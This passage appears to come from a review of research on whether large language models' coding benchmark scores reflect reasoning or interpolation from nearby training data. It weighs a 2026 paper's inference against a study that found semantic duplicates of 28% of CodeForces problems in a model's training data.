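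The 2026 paper nevertheless extends its conclusions to large language models. It argues that these models score above 90% on coding benchmarks because their training data is so extensive that almost any problem lies close to something in it, and suggests that their apparent reasoning is often interpolation. This is an inference from the small models, since the researchers did not measure how far problems lie from any large language model's training data or test whether that distance predicts the model's success.

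Spiesberger and colleagues searched a language model's training data and found that close matches to benchmark problems are common. For 28% of the CodeForces problems, the closest item was a semantic duplicate. This supports the premise that training data lies close to many test problems, but it does not show that closeness explains the scores. Testing that would require comparing a model's accuracy on near and distant problems of equal difficulty, with and without intermediate reasoning. Reasoning could matter a great deal, as intermediate steps did for the models Pruthi and colleagues trained.
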